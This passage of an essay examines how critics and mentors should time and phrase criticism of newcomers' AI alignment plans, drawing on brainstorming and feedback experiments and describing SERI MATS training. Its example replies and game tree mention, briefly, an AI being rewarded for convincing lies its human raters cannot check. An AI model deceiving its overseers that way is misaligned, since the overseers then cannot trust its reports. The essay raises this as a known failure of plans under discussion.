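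The third experiment, with 64 students, combined these conditions. The threat of judgement reduced the average from 77 ideas per four people to 53 when students expected to be assessed separately. It made almost no difference when they expected the experimenters to pool their ideas, with averages of 58 and 57. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if groups do badly because their members are already afraid, an extra threat should harm groups less than it harms people working alone. The difference went in that direction but was far from statistically significant, and the test was weak because each condition had only two sets of four students.

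In the last experiment, 60 students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some worked in separate rooms, with lights showing when anyone else in their set of four was speaking. The average number of ideas from each set of four was:

| Condition | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for others to finish, hearing them | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for others to finish, not hearing them | 46 |
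| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn to speak accounted for 96% of the variation between conditions. Students whose partners couldn't hear them had no reason to fear their partners' opinions, yet they did little better than students whose partners could. So waiting did far more harm to these groups than fear did. Talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups, so lack of time doesn't explain the harm. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later simulated the waiting for people at computer terminals. They hypothesised that a delay between having an idea and expressing it interrupts the search for the next one.

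Groups do badly mainly because people have to wait for others to stop talking. Someone who posts a plan on a forum doesn't have to wait, but the fear of judgement remains. The second experiment is the better guide to this situation because the students worked alone and expected strangers or fellow students to judge the result.

An older experiment comes closer to a newcomer's position among researchers. In 1969 Collaros and Anderson told some members of brainstorming groups that everyone else in their group had worked in such groups before. These people produced the fewest ideas and reported feeling the most inhibited, while groups whose members heard nothing about experience produced the most ideas. Diehl and Stroebe suggested an explanation other than fear of judgement, that people who think everyone else is better qualified also think nobody needs their ideas. A mentor might help a frightened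 newcomer with reassurance about being judged, but a newcomer who feels unneeded has to hear why the group wants their contribution.

### Expecting a judge

Diehl and Stroebe did not rate the ideas in their second experiment, so we can't tell whether the students held back good ideas or bad ones. Teresa Amabile, a psychologist then at Brandeis University, measured quality in two experiments that she ran with Phyllis Goldfarb and Shereen Brackfield (Amabile, 1984, *Social Influences on Creativity*).

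In the first experiment, 48 women students had 20 minutes to write a five-line poem beginning with the word "Joy". Half of them expected expert judges to rate the poem and send them the evaluation. Ten poets rated the poems for creativity on a 40-point scale. The poems averaged 16.7 when the writer had expected an evaluation and 23.1 when she hadn't. In the second experiment, 40 women made a collage that conveyed silliness, and ten artists rated the results. The averages were 18.3 with an expected evaluation and 22.5 without. Both gaps are about one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research.

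Expecting evaluation did not affect the technical quality of the women's collages. It made them more anxious and somewhat more distracted, and those who worried most about the evaluation tended to make the least creative collages. Amabile thinks that people are most creative when they are interested in the task for its own sake, and that expecting evaluation weakens this interest. Her questionnaires supported that explanation only weakly. The women who expected evaluation were less satisfied with their poems but reported about as much interest and enjoyment as the others.

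Amabile found an exception in an earlier experiment, from 1979, in which some participants received specific instructions on how to make a creative collage. Among these participants, those who expected evaluation made collages that the judges rated higher than those of participants who didn't. She concluded that expecting evaluation does harm only on tasks with no clear path to a solution. Inventing an alignment plan is such a task. Checking whether a known failure applies to a plan is closer to following instructions, so a newcomer might do that just as well, or better, when expecting criticism.

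Most of Amabile's early participants were women. In *Gender Differences in the Effects of Extrinsic Motivation on Creativity*, Baer (1998) repeated the collage task with 70 American seventh- and eighth-graders. He told half the classes that he was assessing their artistic ability for the state education department. On a five-point scale, girls scored 2.5 if they expected the assessment and 3.3 if they did not, while boys scored about 2.9 either way.

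Baer then tried a gentler version with 60 seventh-graders, promising ungraded feedback that would focus on their strengths. Girls still scored lower when they expected feedback, 2.3 against 3.0, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Boys' scores hardly changed. Among 81 second-graders, the boys did better when they expected evaluation, 3.2 against 2.6, and the girls did about the same either way. These differences are a poor basis for treating adult men and women differently. Baer assigned whole classes to each condition, usually two per condition, so an unusually good or bad class could account for part of any result. The study of ungraded feedback also tested only the promise of feedback from a stranger, and Baer points out that pupils might react differently to a teacher they already trust.

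Skill may matter more than sex for newcomers to alignment. Baer describes a 1995 conference paper in which Regina Conti and Amabile had computer science students write programs. Highly skilled students wrote less creative programs when they expected evaluation, and less skilled students wrote more creative ones. Baer suggests that the less skilled students would otherwise have made little effort. If the same is true in alignment, the prospect of criticism could help a beginner who would otherwise post a first draft, but make an accomplished machine learning researcher more cautious. Baer also cites a study of poetry by Jonathan Cheek and Stephanie Stahl. Expecting evaluation had no effect overall, but shy people wrote less creatively than others when they expected it.

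### Telling groups to argue

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that Osborn's ban on criticism helped at all. *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, a 2004 paper by Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, compared the ban with the opposite instruction. Groups of five students spent 20 minutes looking for ways to reduce traffic congestion, with one member writing down the ideas. The 52 groups in the San Francisco area were all women, and the 39 in Paris were mostly women.

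The experimenters gave some groups only the task. They also told others to produce many ideas, speak freely and not criticise anyone. They encouraged the rest to speak freely too, but told them to debate and even criticise one another's ideas. Afterwards, everyone wrote down any ideas they had kept to themselves and any new ones. "Total production" is a quarter of the number of ideas the group produced plus the number each person added afterwards.

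| Instructions | Ideas per US group | Ideas per French group | Total production per person, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 19.8 | 15.5 | 5.8 |
| Do not criticise | 23.7 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Debate and criticise | 24.8 | 21.0 | 7.4 |

In both countries, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups given only the task. The difference between the debate groups and groups told not to criticise was much smaller. It was not significant for the groups' ideas in either country, and was significant only for total production with the two countries combined, where the debate groups led by about 9%. The results are good evidence that encouraging criticism did no harm here, but only weak evidence that it was better than forbidding it.

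Scott Berkun, who writes about innovation, makes two further objections in *In Defense of Brainstorming*. He points out that nobody trained the groups to brainstorm or showed them a good session. He also asks whether the debating groups were brainstorming too, since they followed the same instructions apart from the one about criticism. Nemeth and colleagues counted ideas without rating their quality, and they don't report how much the groups criticised. Some of those allowed to criticise may have stayed polite.

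Nemeth and colleagues think permission to criticise may itself reduce fear, because a member who knows that everyone is supposed to criticise has less reason to take it personally. But they prefer another explanation, that real disagreement makes people consider a problem from more sides. In earlier experiments, Nemeth found that a person playing devil's advocate stimulated less creative thought than someone who sincerely disagreed. So when a mentor assigns the role of breaker in the builder-breaker method, a breaker who believes the plan will fail may help the builder more than one who is only doing the exercise.

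Jared Curhan of MIT didn't believe such studies, so he ran a larger test with Tatiana Labuzova and Aditi Mehta, published in 2021 as *Cooperative Criticism*. They held 100 brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in MIT's controversial plans to build in Kendall Square, Cambridge. They told about half the groups to avoid criticism and the rest to feel free to criticise each other's ideas.

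MIT Sloan's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming* describes an experiment that varied whether groups could criticise ideas and how much their members competed. Cooperative groups only had to list ideas, while competitive groups also had to mark one as the most promising. Cooperative groups that were free to criticise produced 16% more ideas than those that had to avoid it, and outside raters judged the ideas 17% more creative. Competitive groups that were free to criticise produced 16% fewer ideas, which the raters judged 23% less creative.

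People in the competitive groups may simply have criticised one another more harshly. Curhan and his colleagues tested this explanation in a laboratory negotiation between a union and a company's management, in which everyone received the same criticism. The criticism helped when two union members were looking for solutions together, and hurt when a union member was working with a manager.

The field experiment is the most relevant of these studies, because its participants cared about the problem and raters judged the quality of their ideas. It also suggests that a small change in the task can make criticism harmful. Many newcomers to alignment compete with each other more than the people in Cambridge did, since they are applying for the same fellowships and grants, or posting on a forum that ranks posts by votes. Curhan advises whoever runs a session to remind people that they are on the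 same team, if this is credible. The reminder is more credible from a mentor who will help with the next version than from a reviewer who is choosing between applicants.

A newcomer often offers all the ideas and receives all the criticism, unlike the members of Curhan's groups, who all offered ideas and could all criticise.

### Criticism from above, from peers and from below

In *Does Negative Feedback Benefit (or Harm) Recipient Creativity* (2020), Kim and Kim used a field quasi-experiment and a laboratory experiment to test whether the effect of criticism depends on who gives it. Supervisors became more creative after negative feedback from the people they supervised, but people became less creative after negative feedback from a supervisor or peer. Kim and Kim argue that supervisors criticised by subordinates concentrate on finding a better way to do the task, while people criticised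 by a boss or peer concentrate on what the criticism implies about them, which leaves less attention for the task. The Institute for Public Relations summarises this reasoning as a matter of power, which supervisors have and their subordinates lack.

According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where Yeun Joon Kim works, the two researchers advise supervisors to limit criticism in the middle of a creative task. They also recommend comparing a person's work with that person's earlier work rather than a colleague's. For example, a mentor could tell a newcomer that the second version of a plan fixes a flaw in the first but has another one.

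Almost all the criticism that newcomers receive comes from people senior to them or from peers, the two harmful sources. Mentors therefore have a reason to show newcomers their own unfinished plans and ask for objections. The mentor may well benefit, and the newcomer gets practice at finding flaws without having to defend anything.

The way a critic gives feedback matters too. In *Feedback valence, feedback style, task autonomy, and achievement orientation* (Zhou, 1998), 210 people did a role-playing task in a laboratory. The most creative ideas came from people who had a lot of freedom in how they worked and received positive feedback in an informational style, meaning that it helped them improve without pressuring them. Negative feedback in a controlling style hindered creativity. The dissertation behind this research, *Feedback sign, feedback style, autonomy, and achievement orientation*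 (Zhou, 1996), found that greater interest in the task did not fully explain the results.

A mentor who thinks a plan fails can't honestly give positive feedback on it, but they can still say exactly which step fails and let the newcomer decide what to do next. Zhou's main result is for a combination of three conditions, including positive feedback, so it doesn't establish how well the other two work without positive feedback.

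Early criticism also affects how other people judge an idea. In one trial summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, expert evaluators saw one another's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical scores than to raise it after seeing better ones, and low scores led them to look harder for weaknesses. The researchers concluded that sharing scores can lead to decisions that guard against failure at the expense of finding the best ideas. The first harsh comment under a forum post could have a similar effect on later readers. A programme with several reviewers can avoid this by having each write down an opinion before reading the others'.

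### Butterfly ideas

Several people on LessWrong have proposed that critics should wait. The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand calls an idea that isn't ready for hard questions a "butterfly idea". She imagines showing a friend a butterfly to demonstrate flight, and the friend crushing it and offering the remains as proof that butterflies can't fly. When she introduces something as a butterfly idea, her friends know she wants encouragement for now. They can also help her explore it without worrying that she will mistake their interest for agreement or a promise to act.

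Van Nostrand has also been the critic. A friend once told her an idea that, if true, would have required a sacrifice from her. She began arguing immediately, and the friend snapped at her to stop ruining their dreams. She calmed down, and they talked at length about what the friend wanted and how they interpreted the evidence. A week later it was clear that all her objections were correct, and the two agreed to drop the idea. She was glad they had talked because she learned more about her friend. But the conversation took a lot of effort, which she would have made only for somebody very close to her. She thinks it would have been perfectly virtuous to wish anyone else good luck and get on with her day.

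Most newcomers don't have a close friend in the field who will do this. Van Nostrand almost never shares butterfly ideas in public, or even in large group chats, because people there read with half their attention and answer a simplified version of what she said. One reader of her proposal instead wanted people to post such ideas publicly with a butterfly symbol at the top. This reader thought people were too eager to punish anything that looked like arrogance. In Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment, an audience of peers reduced the number of ideas by nearly half. That result favours Van Nostrand's caution, although a symbol might help, provided strangers respect it.

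Another LessWrong user suggested "baby criticism" for new ideas. They argued that new ideas are easier to attack than established ones because nobody has yet worked out the best wording, evidence or details. They also argued that criticism discourages new thinkers more than established ones. They wanted readers to assume that every post contains a good idea, praise it warmly, and ask for examples and predictions as if the writer were an expert. They also wanted readers to focus on the parts that seem right but vague rather than the parts that seem wrong.

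A commenter worried that this would let in crackpots, and suggested that writers label their posts on a scale from "just thinking aloud" to "nitpicking welcome". Another asked for real examples of comments that did this well. The person who had proposed baby criticism didn't want to spend time finding any, so they described hypothetical ones instead.

The advice to ask for examples and predictions is good even for a critic who expects to reject the plan, because the answers clarify what the plan is. The assumption that every post contains a good idea is harder to defend, because it is often false if Wentworth is right about newcomers' first ideas. Newcomers also learn nothing from praise once they discover that readers praise everything.

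A third proposal, which LessWrong users call "babble and prune", is to generate ideas freely first and discard the bad ones later. Its supporters think people create and criticise ideas in different ways that don't mix well. This is close to what Osborn intended and has the same weakness, since Curhan's cooperative groups did better when they criticised ideas while generating them.

Van Nostrand's experience seems to conflict with Curhan's results, because her friends' criticism did damage even though they are on her side. This may be because the ideas were of different kinds. People in Curhan's groups listed suggestions on a flipchart and could offer another if someone objected to one. Van Nostrand is describing a single idea that depends on context and on intuitions she can't yet put into words. She can't answer an objection to it, even a mistaken one, until she has worked out what she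 means. If this is right, critics should wait while a newcomer is still trying to say what the idea is, but can criticise it right away if the newcomer can state it clearly and has other ideas.

### From twenty minutes to several months

Most of these experiments count ideas, but alignment needs good ones. The number matters if more ideas mean more good ideas. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment they did. The number of good ideas rose closely with the total, and average quality stayed about the same. Suppose that each idea has an independent 1% chance of being useful. The chance that at least one of N ideas is useful is then

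1 − 0.99^N

This is 23% with 26 ideas, the average for students who expected an audience, and 38% with 47, the average for those who didn't.

The calculation fails if the ideas share a flaw. Twenty ways of using one AI to watch another may all depend on the first AI being trustworthy, in which case they count as little more than one idea. Somebody also has to recognise the useful idea. Diehl and Stroebe's assistants rated suggestions about guest workers for originality and feasibility, but didn't have to find out whether the suggestions would work. Finding that out can take months in alignment, so a mentor might prefer five different ideas to fifty similar ones.

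The experiments also leave out the main reason to criticise an alignment plan, which is that the critic may know something the newcomer doesn't. Nobody in Nemeth's groups knew how to end traffic jams. Members could stimulate or discourage each other by criticising, but they couldn't point out that somebody had already tried a proposal and explain why it had failed. An experienced alignment researcher often can. The experiments therefore probably underestimate the value of early criticism from a well-informed person, and they provide little evidence about criticism from someone who has only skimmed the plan.

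Fear's effect could be weaker or stronger over a longer period. A student with 15 minutes and a judge watching from behind a mirror can't write something bad and improve it privately. A researcher who will show a mentor their work in three months can fill a notebook with bad ideas first. But fear can also last. Alex Turner's worries about upvotes and hostile comments affected how he worked for much of his doctorate, and no experiment here followed anyone for that long. Many of the students took part to meet a course requirement, whereas most newcomers chose alignment because they care about it. According to Amabile's theory, newcomers therefore have more interest to lose, though caring about alignment might also make them more willing to put up with criticism.

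A mentorship programme could test how the timing of criticism affects newcomers. It could randomly assign half its participants to hear the standard objections to their plans on the first day, and the other half to hear the same objections, from the same mentors, after two weeks. Three months later, researchers who didn't know which group a participant was in would rate the resulting work. The programme would also have to count how many participants had given up. A single cohort would probably be too small to detect anything but a large effect, so several programmes would need to pool their results.

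Until better evidence is available, the harm that waiting could do is a better guide to when to criticise than laboratory studies are. Letting a newcomer develop a plan in private for a few days risks very little, since even a hopeless plan will waste only those days. But if the newcomer is about to leave a job or apply for a year's funding on the strength of the plan, the critic should raise the objection immediately, even if the idea is still undeveloped.

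## How fast and how blunt the reply should be

Almost everyone agrees that when a newcomer is about to commit to a plan that won't work, somebody should say so. Defenders of fast, blunt feedback think critics should do this nearly every time, immediately and without softening the criticism. Their arguments are good, and people who are contemptuous of newcomers often use them too, but they support speed and clarity much better than they support contempt.

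### Years spent on a wrong plan

A newcomer can spend years on a wrong direction, perhaps as many as the five in Wentworth's guess. Delaying criticism can also make it harder to accept. Wei Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some problems, such as AI-powered manipulation, may take decades to solve. Dai worries that if nobody warns people about this early, a movement to solve such problems will produce a group whose livelihoods and status depend on believing they have a good approach. A newcomer with a grant and a blog could come to depend on an idea in the same way.

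However, Wentworth's five years was an estimate of how long people take to become useful, not how long they spend on their first plan. They presumably spend much of that time learning things that a quick rejection can't teach them. A rejection saves only the time the newcomer would have spent on that plan, and only if it is correct. Someone who hears about a flaw two weeks late has lost only two weeks, so the critic usually has time to read the plan properly, unless the newcomer is about to commit to it.

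### Flaws that are cheap to fix early

Said Achmiz, a frequent critic on LessWrong, argues for speed in *Formative vs. summative evaluations*. He takes the distinction from usability engineering, which studies how easily people can use a product. A formative evaluation tests unfinished work in order to improve it. Designers start before writing any code, by showing people sketches on paper, and they test again with each prototype. A summative evaluation judges a product that is essentially finished, after the team has made all the important decisions. A bad result could in theory stop the release, but Achmiz says this doesn't really happen.

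He thinks the same applies to ideas. In his view, commenters should ask for an example or question a basic assumption "immediately", before people write a dozen more posts that take the idea for granted. He also defends very short comments. A request for examples is one part of an evaluation that several people carry out together, so he thinks it makes no sense to compare it with a full review.

One commenter agreed about the timing but pointed out that people usually explain new ideas badly, even good ones. An early critic therefore has to separate fixable faults, such as a poor explanation, from faults at the core of the idea. The commenter had faced this problem when offering bounties for mathematical results. A counterexample to a minor detail would show only that the problem needed rewording, while one that ruled out anything similar would be worth much more. The commenter also recommended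 asking for a real-world example rather than a definition, because very few people can define their own terms accurately.

Another commenter objected that criticism can demoralise people or waste their time on side issues. Achmiz answered that critics should ask whether a criticism is correct and relevant, and that people should try to overcome their dislike of hearing it. In his experience, people with high status call criticism "unconstructive" to protect themselves. Someone else gave a better reason to distrust the word. If critics may only raise a problem when they can offer a solution, nobody can point out an unsolved problem. This would be a bad rule for alignment, where many of the central problems are unsolved.

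Even Achmiz wants moderators to discourage personal insults, with very rare exceptions. His analogy to formative evaluation also gives critics a reason to care how a newcomer responds to criticism. A formative evaluation succeeds if the next version is better. A design team keeps working after a bad test because that is its job, but a newcomer can leave without producing a next version.

### Criticism that people misread

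Critics sometimes soften a verdict so much that the newcomer doesn't notice it. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) explains that teachers, too, may tone down or withhold criticism for fear of discouraging a student, which deprives the student of a chance to improve. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) points out that students who receive a lot of praise for mediocre work may conclude that the teacher expects little of them.

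But students also misread plain criticism. They can see that the teacher has found mistakes but have to guess why the teacher is pointing them out, and Kalkstein and colleagues report that some decide the teacher thinks they are stupid. A contemptuous critic confirms that guess. Mockery can also obscure the objection, as it did in *Godzilla Strategies*. Critics who want newcomers to understand should state the verdict plainly and add a sentence about why they took the trouble to reply.

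### Reviewers with little time

Far more people can write a plan than can judge one, and a researcher who spent an hour on every plan would have little time left for research. Achmiz advises writers who keep getting the same bad criticism to answer it once in public, then link to the answer. Critics who keep seeing the same plan can do this too.

A short reply can still be polite. Adding an insult to "This fails because the raters can't check the answers, and this page explains why" saves no time and may start an argument that takes hours. The greater risk of a short reply is that the critic has skimmed the plan and linked to an objection to a different one. Critics can reduce this risk by admitting that they skimmed the plan and asking which step makes it different from the one the page criticizes.

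Language models may also save reviewers some time. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating* reports a randomised experiment in which AI feedback improved students' revised essays about as much as a teacher's feedback did, and both worked better than no feedback. Students were more motivated after hearing from the teacher, apparently because they felt more connected to the person responding. A programme could use an AI to compare each plan with known objections, then have a mentor add a few sentences. The mentor would have to check the AI's work, because a beginner may not notice when a well-written objection is wrong.

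### A system that won't be gentle

The last argument for harshness, that a dangerous AI will make no allowances for a promising beginner, justifies being harsh about the plan but not about the person. A failure story should be as severe as the critic can honestly make it, and Christiano rejects his own methods over a single plausible failure. But the AI in such a story defeats the plan by exploiting a weak step, so calling the newcomer incompetent doesn't test the plan any harder.

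Some people would answer that researchers need practice at being attacked, and that polite groups miss errors. Ruben Bloom, writing as Ruby (2018), describes a setting where this worked in *Conversational Cultures*. At his Orthodox Jewish high school in Australia, he spent one to three hours each morning debating the meaning of difficult phrases in the Talmud with a study partner. Bloom calls this combat culture, where people say flatly that someone is wrong and put little effort into softening it. In what he calls nurture culture, people filter what they say and pay more attention to how others feel. In a follow-up, *Combat vs Nurture Cultural Genesis*, he cautions that these are fuzzy, overlapping clusters of behaviour.

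After readers pointed out that conversations differ in more ways than these, Bloom distinguished how adversarial a discussion is from how much effort people put into looking after each other's feelings. People can be combative and considerate at once, as in his example of fencing practice. Each fencer tries to win, but also takes care not to injure the other and would stop at the first sign of injury.

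Bloom and his study partner were classmates, met every day, and took turns attacking and defending. A newcomer who gets one comment from a stranger has no such history and can't easily tell friendly bluntness from hostility. One manager who encourages combat culture at work warns new employees about it and tells them nobody means any offence. A mentor could do the same in a sentence before giving the first criticism.

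### What experiments on tone have found

The most cited evidence on feedback is *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi that combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of those who received none. But in more than a third of the effects, people did worse after feedback. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain this.

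Kluger and DeNisi thought the effect of feedback depends on where it directs people's attention. They argued that feedback is likely to help a great deal when the task is familiar and the feedback helps people learn, shows how far they are from a standard, and doesn't turn their attention to themselves. Harsh critique is often aimed at a person's competence, which does turn their attention to themselves. Inventing an alignment plan is also unfamiliar to newcomers, however kind the critic is, so mentors shouldn't expect gains as large as the best ones in the meta-analysis.

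*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people. People learned less after hearing that they had failed than after hearing that they had succeeded, whether the message was about "your answer" or "the answer". This suggests that avoiding the word "your" isn't enough to keep attention on the task. Telling people to expect an easy or a hard task didn't help either. But in the last experiment, when people also received brief instructions on the rule behind the task, the harm disappeared, and in some conditions those who had failed learned new material better than those who had succeeded. This favours giving the reason along with the verdict, though learning a rule in one session is much simpler than repairing an alignment plan.

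Some direct evidence also favours bluntness. In *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance*, people who received negative feedback did better than people who received positive feedback. Among those who received negative feedback, people given more credible feedback set higher goals and did better. Credibility made no significant difference among those who received positive feedback. A critic who misstates the plan gives the newcomer a good reason not to believe the verdict, so reading the plan carefully may make a blunt reply more effective than forceful wording would.

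The psychologist Robert Baron tested harshness more directly in *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988). In the first study, 83 undergraduates received either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. The constructive criticism was specific and considerate, and it didn't blame poor work on the student's own shortcomings. The destructive criticism lacked these qualities. Students who received it reported more anger and tension, and said they would be more likely to resist the critic in future disagreements.

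In the second study, Baron gave 106 undergraduates constructive criticism, destructive criticism or no feedback on a first task. Those who received destructive criticism set lower goals for two further tasks and had less confidence in their ability to do them than the other two groups. In the third, 108 employees of a food-processing company rated 14 possible causes of conflict at work, and rated badly delivered criticism as more important than competition over resources or disputes about who was responsible for what.

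These results count against harsh critique, and the comparison with no feedback suggests that giving none can do less damage than contempt. But Baron's destructive criticism was vague as well as inconsiderate, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the insults and how much from the lack of detail. A contemptuous critic who names the exact step that fails might do less harm. Baron's constructive criticism was considerate as well as specific, so the study didn't test plain, specific criticism with no attempt at kindness.

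Newcomers may dislike even good criticism. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Performance Appraisals* describes a study in which the employees most interested in learning were also unhappy with negative feedback, which surprised the researchers. So a mentor shouldn't assume that someone who asks for honest criticism will enjoy it, or that someone upset by criticism learned nothing from it.

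### High standards and a stated belief

Another group of experiments left the criticism unchanged and varied the message that came with it. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and White undergraduates detailed, largely negative feedback on an essay from a White reviewer. Some received only the criticism, and some also received general praise. The rest were also told that the reviewer had high standards and believed they could meet them. This message, which psychologists call wise feedback, made Black students more motivated and less likely to suspect the reviewer of bias. General praise did no better than criticism alone. White students responded similarly in every condition. In later experiments, neither high standards nor reassurance was enough without the other.

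Yeager and colleagues tested the method in a middle school. In their first study, 44 seventh-graders, half of them Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their White teachers marked the drafts as usual, with suggestions, corrections and some encouragement. The researchers then randomly attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting to each draft. One said the teacher was giving the comments "because I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said they were "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers didn't know who had received which note.

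Students had about a week to revise the essay if they wanted to. Among Black students, 64% of those who got the first note revised it, compared with 27% of those who got the second. Among White students, it was 82% and 64%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each group had only 11 students, so the difference among Black students was between seven revisions and three.

In the second study, another 44 students had to revise their essays, which the teachers then marked out of 15. Black students who received the high-expectations note averaged 11.5, against 9.3 for those who received the other note. White students averaged 12.1 and 11.6, again not a significant difference. Students of both races made about twice as many of the teacher's corrections if they received the high-expectations note. In both studies, the note most helped the Black students who trusted the school least beforehand.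 According to the UT Austin College of Liberal Arts, later research on wise feedback found fewer discipline incidents the following year and higher college enrolment more than five years later.

These are large effects for one sentence, and the samples were small. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result with 94 undergraduates. These students trusted their university and instructors at both the start and end of the semester. That could explain the failure, since Yeager and colleagues found little or no benefit for students with high trust. The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked, or specific to children of that age.

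If trust is the explanation, the note should help a stranger who suspects that the field looks down on outsiders more than it would help a fellow who has already been through a selection process. No experiment has tested this on people new to alignment. The note also has to be credible. Yeager and colleagues included only students with B and C averages because they thought it would seem insincere to failing students. A critic who has read one forum post by a stranger usually doesn't know whether that person can meet a high standard, and shouldn't claim to. The critic can say something narrower that they do know, such as that they are replying in detail because the newcomer described the plan clearly enough to check.

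### A calculation for 100 newcomers

The two fears about criticism, wasted years and lost ideas, can go into one calculation. Suppose that 100 newcomers each propose a plan and that 90 of the plans would fail. Every number here is an assumption, because nobody has measured any of them in alignment:

- A newcomer who stays in the field and drops a failing plan early saves two years.
- A vague reply persuades 10 of the 90 to do this. A blunt reply persuades 45, and so does a harsh one.
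- Compared with no reply, a vague reply makes two extra people leave the field, a blunt reply five and a harsh reply 15.
- Each person who leaves had a 2% chance of eventually producing an important idea.
- An important idea is worth V years of an ordinary researcher's work.

The net benefit in researcher-years is then

2 × (number who drop a failing plan) − 0.02 × V × (number who leave)

| Reply | Years saved | Net benefit if V = 100 | Net benefit if V = 1,000 |
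|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 20 | 16 | −20 |
| Blunt | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Harsh | 90 | 60 | −210 |

Whether early rejection is worthwhile depends mainly on V, the value of an important idea measured in years of ordinary work. Blunt replies are better than no reply if V is below 900 and worse if it is above. The other inputs matter less because they have limits. Even if all 90 newcomers dropped their plans and each saved five years, the total would be 450 years. But nobody knows whether an important alignment idea is worth 50 years of ordinary work or 50,000. People who think the field needs one great insight should therefore worry more about driving newcomers away than people who think it mostly needs many competent researchers.

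The choice between blunt and harsh replies depends much less on V. If both persuade the same number of people and harsh replies drive more away, blunt replies are better however much an idea is worth. To defend harshness, someone has to claim that contempt persuades people whom a plain refusal wouldn't. With V at 100, the ten extra departures lose 20 years, so harsh replies would have to persuade ten more people to break even. With V at 1,000, they would have to persuade 100 more, but only 45 of the 90 remain unpersuaded. Baron's students said that destructive criticism would make them more likely to resist the critic, which is some evidence that contempt doesn't persuade more people.

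The calculation leaves out the good plans that critics reject by mistake and the ordinary research that people who leave would have done. Counting either would make early rejection look worse. The calculation also assumes that people who leave are as likely as anyone else to have an important idea.

### One reply, three ways

Suppose a newcomer proposes training an AI to explain its plans in plain English. People would reward explanations that seem honest, and overseers would then read them and block any dangerous plans.

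A vague reply might be:

> Thanks for sharing this interesting direction! Honesty may be hard to evaluate, so it could be worth looking at the existing literature. I'd love to see where you take it.

The objection is in there, but a hopeful reader could easily take it for a minor detail and apply for a year's funding.

A blunt reply might be:

> I don't think this works. People can only reward explanations that look honest to them, so when the AI knows something they can't check, training rewards a convincing lie as much as the truth. I'm about 90% sure this defeats the plan as written. I'd change my mind if you had a way to catch lies that a careful reader would believe. ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge is about this problem, and you've described your plan clearly enough to compare it with that work.

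A harsh reply might be:

> Everyone suggests this in their first week. People obviously can't tell whether the explanation is honest. You'd know that if you had done any of the reading. If you can't see it for yourself, you should leave this to people who can.

The second sentence of the harsh reply contains the same correct objection as the blunt reply. The rest of the harsh reply is about the newcomer and would not help them fix the plan.

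## How mentorship programmes give feedback

A mentor in a training programme works with the same newcomer for weeks or months, while someone who comments on a forum post may get only one chance to influence them. The mentor can therefore hold an objection back, repeat one that didn't get through, or let other newcomers do the criticising. Alignment programmes have used this freedom in very different ways since 2022. Nobody has compared the programmes in a controlled experiment, but organisers and participants have described several of them in detail.

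Newcomers got much of this feedback at SERI MATS, which in winter 2022 offered seminars, workshops and an independent research project with an experienced mentor. Applicants answered questions specific to the mentor they wanted. The 17 mentors included Wentworth, Hubinger, Pope, Turner and Soares, who disagree about which alignment ideas are good, so two newcomers with the same plan could have heard opposite verdicts from different mentors.

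### The alignment game tree

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth explained the methods he used at MATS in summer 2022. One of them, the alignment game tree, applies the builder-breaker method to many plans at once. Rohan, who joined Wentworth's next group, gives the instructions in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*:

1. Form a group of two or three and open a shared document.
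2. One person lists as many alignment proposals as possible.
3. The others write a way to break each proposal underneath it.
4. The proposer adds repairs under the objections, and the others attack the repairs.
5. The group covers many proposals rather than following one to the end.

Part of a tree might look like this:

- Train an AI on people's ratings of its answers.
  - People will reward a convincing lie as much as the truth.
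    - Give the raters a second AI that points out mistakes.
      - The raters can't tell whether the second AI is right.
- Have two AIs argue in front of a human judge.
  - The judge can't follow the argument if the subject is too hard.

Both proposals fail because people can't check what the AIs tell them. Four weeks later, Rohan's group played again. To prepare, participants read the parts of *AGI Ruin* and the "why not just" posts that most directly challenged their favourite strategies. During the game, they looked for failures that recurred across different proposals. Wentworth thinks these failures are the core problems that researchers have to face directly.

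This is an easy way to receive criticism because the critic is another trainee, the criticism covers only one line in a long list, and the proposer can move on to the next. In his post on newcomers' bad ideas, johnswentworth writes that people make faster progress if they aren't too attached to their own plan, and that having a second or third approach helps them let go of the first. He prefers newcomers to do such exercises with their peers rather than with someone whose judgement they would hesitate to question.

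Peers acting as critics may not know the objections to a proposal. Rohan found that playing quickly required knowing many proposals and their flaws by heart, and suggested that people who don't should look them up as they go. In the summer version, about 15 people wrote in one document, and many complained that it was unmanageable. Wentworth found the chaos delightful, but thought that dedicated critics and better organisation might help.

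Wentworth wants the game to make people converge. He, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, had all ended up working on roughly the same subproblem, ontology identification, which means matching the concepts people use to whatever an AI uses internally. Christiano got there within months of adopting the builder-breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. If this subproblem is central, the game could spare newcomers years of work on such approaches. But agreement among three people is weak evidence that it is central, especially when one of them chose the examples.

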